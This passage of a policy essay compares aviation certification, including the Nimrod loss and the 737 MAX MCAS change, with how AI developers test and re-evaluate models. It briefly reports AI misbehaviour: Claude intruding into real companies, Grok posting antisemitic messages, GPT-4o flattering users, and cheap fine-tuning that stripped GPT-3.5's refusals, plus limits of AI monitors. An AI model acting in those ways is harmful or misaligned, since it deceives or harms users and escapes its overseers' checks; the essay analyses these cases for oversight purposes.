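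Aviation also has an example of a safety case that failed. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan just after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people aboard died. Leaking fuel had probably reached a hot pipe. The aircraft's safety case, completed the year before, should have identified this danger. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review in 2009, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". Its writers had left more than 40 per cent of the hazards open, and most people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for over 30 years.

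The Nimrod's safety case failed even though it had a customer and an independent adviser to check it. When an AI developer writes its own safety case, chooses who reads it and decides whether to release the model, even fewer people are in a position to reject the case.

### Millions of trials

AI developers have a strong counterargument, because they can collect trials far faster than any aircraft. At 100 million tasks a day, a popular agent would complete three billion in a month, while ten airliners flying continuously would need 34,000 years to log three billion hours. A developer might then support a claim of one failure in a billion tasks by direct observation, without the indirect evidence that aviation relies on.

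Testing alone can support decisions about common and visible failures. To show that its coding agent ruins a private copy of a program less than once in 1,000 runs, a developer needs 3,000 clean runs, which it could finish within days. Relying on testing alone becomes harder as the failures become rarer and more harmful.

The formula counts only failures that somebody notices. If n trials produce no reported failure and the checks catch a fraction d of real ones, the bound becomes 3/(n × d). If the checks catch every failure, a million clean trials give a bound of three in a million. If they catch only one failure in a hundred, the bound is 300 in a million, or about one in 3,300. For failures nobody thought to look for, d is close to zero and the million trials show almost nothing. A pilot usually knows when the controls stop working, but Anthropic at first missed Claude's intrusions into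 real companies.

Trials may also repeat one another. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 tests made of 100 basic scenarios with 100 variants each, and results within a scenario have a correlation of 0.5. Statisticians divide the total by 1 + (100 − 1) × 0.5, which leaves the equivalent of about 200 independent tests. The bound weakens from three in 10,000 to about one in 67. Adding variants barely helps, because even a million per scenario would equal only about 200 independent tests.

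A second AI model that checks the first one's work is like a spare flight control channel, and it has the weakness that Knight and Leveson found. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. The more accurate models had especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Multiplying the two models' failure rates would therefore badly overstate the safety of the pair.

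Real use provides the most informative trials, but it begins only after the decision those trials are supposed to support. Self-driving cars have the same difficulty. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that it was as safe as American drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night would take 12.5 years, with the public on the same roads throughout.

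Developers can avoid some of this by running a new model on recorded tasks and noting what it would have done, without letting it act. This works well for single decisions, such as whether to flag a payment, but badly for long tasks, because once the model departs from the recorded steps, nobody knows how the website or the customer would have responded.

### Who could block a release

In aviation, the manufacturer carries the burden of proof. If Boeing can't show that the 777-9 meets a rule, the FAA can refuse to certify the aircraft without proving that it would crash. Tests alone can seldom prove or disprove that a design is safe from rare catastrophes, so the party that carries the burden will usually lose. Type certification differs from the laws proposed for AI in the United States mainly in who carries that burden.

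The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy. A developer could not deploy an advanced system without taking part and giving the department the information it requested, and violations would carry fines of at least $1 million a day. But the bill sets no standard that a model must pass, so a developer that cooperated could release a model even if its test results were alarming. The department would also have to draw up a plan for stronger permanent oversight, which Congress would have to consider.

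Anthropic has circulated its own draft AI safety bill in Congress, and Politico published the draft in October 2026. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to "Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash" (The Next Web, October 2026). Evaluators would not need a licence. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

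Under Anthropic's draft, doubt about a model's safety would favour its release, because the government would have to prove the model dangerous. The developer would understand the model far better than the government does, and the government might have to rely on evidence the developer had gathered. The FAA's 2021 letter would not have met this standard. In it, the FAA said that Boeing's data were immature and that one incident was unexplained, but did not claim that a crash was imminent.

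One reason to make blocking a model difficult is that an official with the power to refuse any model could use it against a company the government dislikes. A court provides some protection against this. Delay also does more harm when products change quickly. An airliner that arrives seven years late can still sell for decades, whereas a model held back for one year would be obsolete. Strict approval might also favour the largest developers, which can best afford the paperwork.

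These points support a fast approval process with a right of appeal more strongly than they support putting the burden of proof on the government. Congress could require developers to prove their case only for agents that can do severe harm, and could set a deadline for the regulator to answer. Any bill that has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse with the current Congress and have to be reintroduced.

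## Design changes after testing

Test evidence concerns one particular design, whoever carries the burden of proof. Premise 6 is that people will use the same design that was tested. Manufacturers keep altering aircraft for decades after certification, so aviation has detailed rules for deciding when the old evidence still applies.

### What a type certificate covers

A type certificate approves a type design. *Type design* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024) defines this as the product's drawings and specifications, together with the dimensions, materials and processes that determine its strength. A correctly shaped wing part therefore doesn't match the design if the factory hardened the metal incorrectly. To receive a standard airworthiness certificate, each aircraft must conform to the type design and be in condition for safe operation. Walsh reports that Boeing regained the authority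 to perform this check in July 2026.

An accident in January 2024 shows why the check matters. A panel that filled an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 minutes after take-off. To repair nearby rivets, workers at Boeing's factory had removed the four bolts that held the panel in place, and nobody had put them back. Flight tests of a correctly built prototype could not have revealed this mistake.

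AI developers have an advantage here because a computer can confirm in seconds that a server holds an exact copy of the weights the testers examined. But the weights are only part of the system. In August and September 2025, three faults in the software and hardware that ran Anthropic's models made some of Claude's answers worse, although the weights had not changed. In the worst hour, one of the faults affected 16 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic needed weeks to find the causes, partly because its routine evaluations had not detected the problems users were reporting.

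### Minor, major and significant changes

The US rules in eCFR's *Changes to Type Certificates* classify design changes as minor or major. A minor change has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, strength, reliability, operation or anything else that affects airworthiness, and all other changes are major.

| Effect of the change | What the manufacturer must do |
|---|---|
| No appreciable effect on airworthiness (minor) | Follow a method the FAA accepts; it may approve the change before sending any data |
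| Appreciable effect (major) | Supply data and show that the change, and the areas it affects, meet the rules |
| So extensive that almost everything needs checking again | Apply for a new type certificate |

The FAA expects a manufacturer that holds a type certificate to classify its own changes first. The FAA then decides whether a change is so extensive that it requires a new type certificate. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Changes requiring a new type certificate* limits this requirement to changes in design, power, thrust or weight.

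By default, a changed aircraft must meet the edition of the rules in force when the manufacturer applies for approval of the change. The manufacturer may use older standards for parts that the change doesn't affect, for changes that the FAA finds not to be significant, and where the newer standard would be impractical or add little safety. A change is automatically significant if it alters the aircraft's general configuration or principles of construction, or if the assumptions behind the original certification no longer hold.

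The FAA must also consider each change together with all relevant earlier ones. It adopted this approach in 2000. According to its *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2000), manufacturers were then producing fewer completely new designs and more products with many changes to old ones. Small approved changes had added up to large differences from the original designs. *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2013) explains that the manufacturer has to evaluate the change and its effect on the product, but does not have to recertify the whole product.

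Letting manufacturers build on an old design makes sense because the unchanged parts keep their service record. But the manufacturer has to identify every part the change affects, and may have commercial reasons to keep that list short.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020) describes the 737 MAX as the 12th derivative of an airliner that the FAA first certified in 1967. The FAA granted the MAX an amended type certificate on 8 March 2017. Boeing was competing with the Airbus A320neo and wanted an aircraft that existing 737 pilots could fly with little new training. The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020) reports that the Indonesian airline Lion Air wanted simulator training for its pilots and that, according to sources, Boeing talked the airline out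 of it.

The 737 MAX's engines were larger and mounted further forward than those on earlier 737s, which made the nose rise too easily in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which pushed the nose down by turning the stabiliser, the horizontal part of the tail. Boeing originally meant it for steep turns at high speed. During test flights in 2016, pilots found that the aircraft also handled poorly as it approached a stall at low speed, and Boeing extended MCAS to cover those conditions.

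| | Original MCAS | Extended MCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions | Steep turns at high speed | Also the approach to a stall at low speed |
| Signals needed to start it | High angle of attack and high load factor | High angle of attack alone was enough |
| Largest movement each time | 0.6 degrees | 2.5 degrees |

Flight testing exposed a handling problem before the aircraft carried any passengers, but the fix then invalidated part of the earlier safety analysis.

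A fourfold increase in tail movement may be harmless if the aircraft is slow and close to a stall. The force on a tail rises with the square of the airspeed, so 2.5 degrees at half the speed has about the same effect as 0.6 degrees at full speed. But MCAS used only one of the MAX's two angle-of-attack sensors on any flight. If that sensor wrongly showed a high angle, the software could make the larger movement when the aircraft was flying fast and nowhere near a stall.

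Boeing relied on pilots to deal with such a failure. It expected crews who had never heard of MCAS to recognise a familiar problem, a stabiliser moving by itself, and respond within about four seconds. The software turned the stabiliser at about 0.27 degrees a second, so a pilot who responded in four seconds would stop it after 1.1 degrees, while one who took ten would face the full 2.5 degrees. Boeing had reason to doubt its assumption, because in a simulator in 2012 one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds and judged the result catastrophic. MCAS could also start again five seconds after the pilots had corrected it, and two uncorrected movements would move the stabiliser nearly to its nose-down limit.

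On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air MAX took off from Jakarta with a sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. The crew countered MCAS more than 20 times before the aircraft dived into the sea. On 10 March 2019 a sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX failed soon after take-off from Addis Ababa, and that aircraft crashed too. The crashes killed 189 and 157 people, 346 in all, according to Claims Journal's *Boeing, FAA Failures To Blame For 737 Max Crashes* (2020).

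### Who knew about the change

A July 2020 report by the inspector general of the US Department of Transportation traced how the 737 MAX was certified. Boeing had mentioned MCAS to the FAA in 2012 and 2013 but concentrated on the larger engines and other differences, according to Insurance Journal's *Boeing Withheld Facts on Flight-Control System Blamed for 2 Fatal Crashes* (2020). American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification* adds that Boeing presented MCAS as a modification of the previous model's speed trim system, so it was "not an area of emphasis" for the FAA. Because Boeing had also indicated that MCAS would seldom activate, the FAA did not review it in detail.

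When Boeing gave MCAS more power in 2016, it sent the FAA no certification documents describing the change. The FAA's test pilots knew about it because they were flying the aircraft. The Columbian's *Inspector general report details how Boeing played down MCAS* reports that nobody told the FAA safety engineers responsible for the MAX's systems about the change. The pilots and engineers therefore had different understandings of the aircraft they were approving.

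Members of Congress disagreed about what had failed. When the inspector general's report came out in July 2020, the senior Republicans on the House transportation committee said in AJOT's *Ranking Members Graves, Graves Statement on the DOT Inspector General's Boeing 737* that the FAA had followed its process but relied on assumptions that it and Boeing now had to re-evaluate. In September the committee's Democratic majority blamed faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, concealment by its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". If the Republicans were right, the process itself was the weakness, because it let a much more powerful function go into service with an out-of-date assessment.

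Regulators grounded the MAX in March 2019, and the FAA cleared it to fly again 20 months later. Boeing had rewritten MCAS to compare both sensors, to act only once each time they showed a high angle, and to use less force than the pilots could apply against it. Pilots now had to train in a simulator. The Senate Commerce Committee found that, during the re-examination, Boeing had inappropriately influenced the FAA simulator tests meant to check the assumption about how quickly pilots react to an MCAS failure.

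In December 2020 Congress passed a reform law that changed the rules on delegation and required applicants to disclose safety-critical information about their designs. The FAA's *N 8110.120* explains how to label this information clearly in applications for new or amended certificates. Such labelling would have made the expanded version of MCAS harder to overlook, but only if Boeing had sent the documents. In August 2024 the FAA standardised the criteria for safety assessments of airliner systems, including flight controls.

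The smaller MAX 7 took far longer to approve. The FAA (2026) certified it on 3 August, after what it called "almost a decade of extensive review". It first required changes to the flight-control software and the crew alerts. It also required a redesigned engine anti-ice system, because the old one could overheat the engine inlet and weaken the structure around it. In October, *FAA finds Boeing 737 software issue isn’t a safety hazard* (Johnsson, 2026) reported a finding that removed an obstacle to certifying the larger MAX 10. The decade is an unreliable measure of how long careful re-examination takes, since it includes the grounding and the time Boeing spent redesigning parts. But it suggests that a regulator that has once accepted too little evidence about a change may demand a great deal for years afterwards.

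### What can change in an AI system

The 737 MAX's problems followed a single change to one function. An AI agent can change in at least six ways after its developer evaluates it, and several of these don't alter the model itself.

| What changes | Example | Evidence to collect again |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Further training on new examples | All the tests of behaviour, including those on unrelated tasks |
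| Instructions | A standing order to be more outspoken | Tests of behaviour with the complete new instructions |
| Tools | Access to email | Tests of the new tool, alone and combined with the older ones |
| Permissions | A higher spending limit | An analysis of the worst possible damage, then trials at the new limit |
| Surrounding software | A different monitor or memory system | Tests of the safeguards with planted faults |
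| Users' methods | A newly published way round a safeguard | Tests of the safeguard against that method |

A small change to a model can greatly affect its safety. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo further on only ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents, and it then complied with nearly any harmful request. They also found that training on harmless data weakened the model's refusals, though less severely. A company could therefore damage a model's safeguards unintentionally while adapting it to its own business.

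A model's instructions can matter as much. In July 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot, posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler on the social network X. xAI blamed an update, active for 16 hours, to the software that supplied Grok's instructions, and said the underlying model was not the cause. Instructions and software can also improve a model's behavior, as ChatGPT's did when they made OpenAI's model much less prone to attack infrastructure. A developer that tests a model inside one product therefore can't assume that the result applies to another.

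The aviation rule on assumptions is the most useful part to borrow. A developer could write down the assumptions behind each piece of evidence, for example that the agent can't send messages or that a person reads every draft. If a change made one of those assumptions false, the developer would have to reassess the evidence that depends on it, however small the change looked. Under such a rule, Boeing would have had to reassess MCAS as soon as the system could activate without a high load factor.

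The rule that limits re-examination to the affected areas is harder to apply to AI. An engineer who alters a wing flap can trace the loads into the neighbouring structure, but nobody can reliably predict how changing a model's weights for one task will affect its behaviour on others. A developer should therefore repeat all its behavioural tests after every training update. This is less of a burden than retesting an airliner, because computers can run most of the tests overnight.

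Comparing each version only with the one before it can also hide a gradual decline. Suppose a developer accepts any update that raises the rate of serious failures by no more than 10 per cent. If 12 updates in a row each raise it by the full 10 per cent, they all pass, but the final rate is about 3.1 times the starting rate (1.1¹²). The FAA's requirement to consider earlier changes addresses this problem. A developer can address it by also comparing each new version with the last one that had a full evaluation.

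### How fast the versions arrive

Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November 2026. It was the company's fourth model in seven weeks, as the testing firm Artificial Analysis reported that month in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*. The four were not necessarily replacements for one another, since models in a family often differ in size and price, but each has its own weights and needs its own evidence. An outside examination as long as METR's investigation of Claude's hacking incidents, which was due to last eight weeks, would have taken longer than the whole series of releases.

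Developers' policies include some rules on when to evaluate again. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its main policy on severe risks, called for a comprehensive assessment when a model was notably more capable than the last one assessed. This meant either a fourfold increase in effective computing power, which also counts improvements in training methods, or six months of accumulated improvements from further training and better ways of using the model. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers smaller updates if they bring unexpectedly large gains in capability, and changes in how people can use an existing model, such as major new features, if these make earlier safety reports inaccurate.

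OpenAI's provision on new features resembles the aviation rule on assumptions and is a better template than the other triggers, which mainly detect gains in dangerous capabilities. A model can become more harmful without becoming more capable. For example, the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter its users would probably not have met any of those triggers.

Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that trained the original. This threshold is clear and easy to check, but fine-tuning on the ten examples that disabled GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards would fall far below it.

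Medical regulation offers a compromise between freezing a product and approving every update separately. The US Food and Drug Administration lets the maker of an AI medical device describe planned changes in advance, together with the tests that each must pass. If the agency approves the plan, the maker can introduce those changes without a new application. The approach works best for foreseeable updates, such as retraining a scan reader on images from a new machine. It would have helped little with the 2016 extension of MCAS, which Boeing had not planned.

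### Systems that keep learning

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in July 2024, addresses the same problem for AI aboard aircraft. It distinguishes between "learned" and "learning" AI. A learned system is fixed once its training ends. The designer can use data from service to train a better version, but each new version has to go through safety assurance before use, which limits how often the system can be updated. The FAA wants assurance methods that are proportionate to the size of each change, but it has not yet worked out what they should be.

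A learning system keeps changing while it operates, so nobody can approve each version. The FAA would have to judge the learning process itself, and the agency suggests that such systems may need new regulations, active monitoring or repeated certification. A system might learn something false or peculiar and become less safe than it was when approved. In 2024 the FAA gave these systems lower priority and expected research on them to stay at an early stage for more than three years.

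Learned systems fit poorly into existing certification because a trained network consists of numbers that its designer can't trace to written requirements. The FAA hoped to have agreed methods for the most critical learned systems within three to five years. It planned to gain experience first with lower-risk uses, including experimental aircraft and small drones.

The FAA planned to update the roadmap periodically but doesn't seem to have published a second version. ED-324, the planned industry standard for certifying AI in aviation, is still under development, according to the *Annual Report 2025* (2026) of EUROCAE, a European aviation standards body. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) reports that it is still unclear how to certify such systems with confidence.

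Most AI models that the public uses are "learned" in the FAA's terms, because their weights stay fixed between releases. But an agent that saves notes about its work and reads them the next day can behave differently without any change to its weights. If it records a mistaken shortcut on Monday, it may apply the shortcut to every customer on Tuesday. The agent as a whole is therefore "learning", even though its model is learned, and an evaluation that starts with an empty memory shows only how the agent behaves before it has saved any notes. Testers could run some evaluations with memories copied from agents that have been in use for a long time, and developers could limit what an agent may store or clear its memory at intervals.

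### The case for fast updates

Defenders of frequent releases can argue that a rule that slows every change also slows repairs. The MAX supports their argument. After the Lion Air crash, Boeing began work on new software while the aircraft kept flying, and the FAA reminded pilots how to handle a stabiliser that moved by itself. In December 2018, the agency's analysts estimated that without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The Ethiopian Airlines crash happened 132 days after the Lion Air crash, before the new software was ready. By contrast, OpenAI began withdrawing its flattering version of GPT-4o three days after releasing it.

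This is a strong argument against treating an urgent repair like an ordinary change. But grounding the fleet would have saved the Ethiopian Airlines passengers, and that needed no new software. OpenAI also withdrew the version at fault, returning to an earlier one that people had already used for some time. Going back is usually safer than a hurried patch because the evidence gathered on the old version still applies, as long as the tools and instructions around it have not changed.

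A patch is a new design and can introduce new faults. Suppose each patch removes one unit of expected harm but has a one in ten chance of adding a fault that causes 100 units. Nine patches out of ten are improvements, yet the average patch adds nine units of harm. Patching quickly helps when faults are visible and mild, but it makes things worse if the rare bad patch is severe enough.

On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, sent out a faulty update to its security software. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then about 8.5 million Windows computers had crashed. Technicians had to repair many of them by hand, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights. CrowdStrike had classed the update as new data rather than a new version of the program, so it had tested the update less thoroughly and sent it to all its customers at once. It has since begun to release such updates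 in stages.
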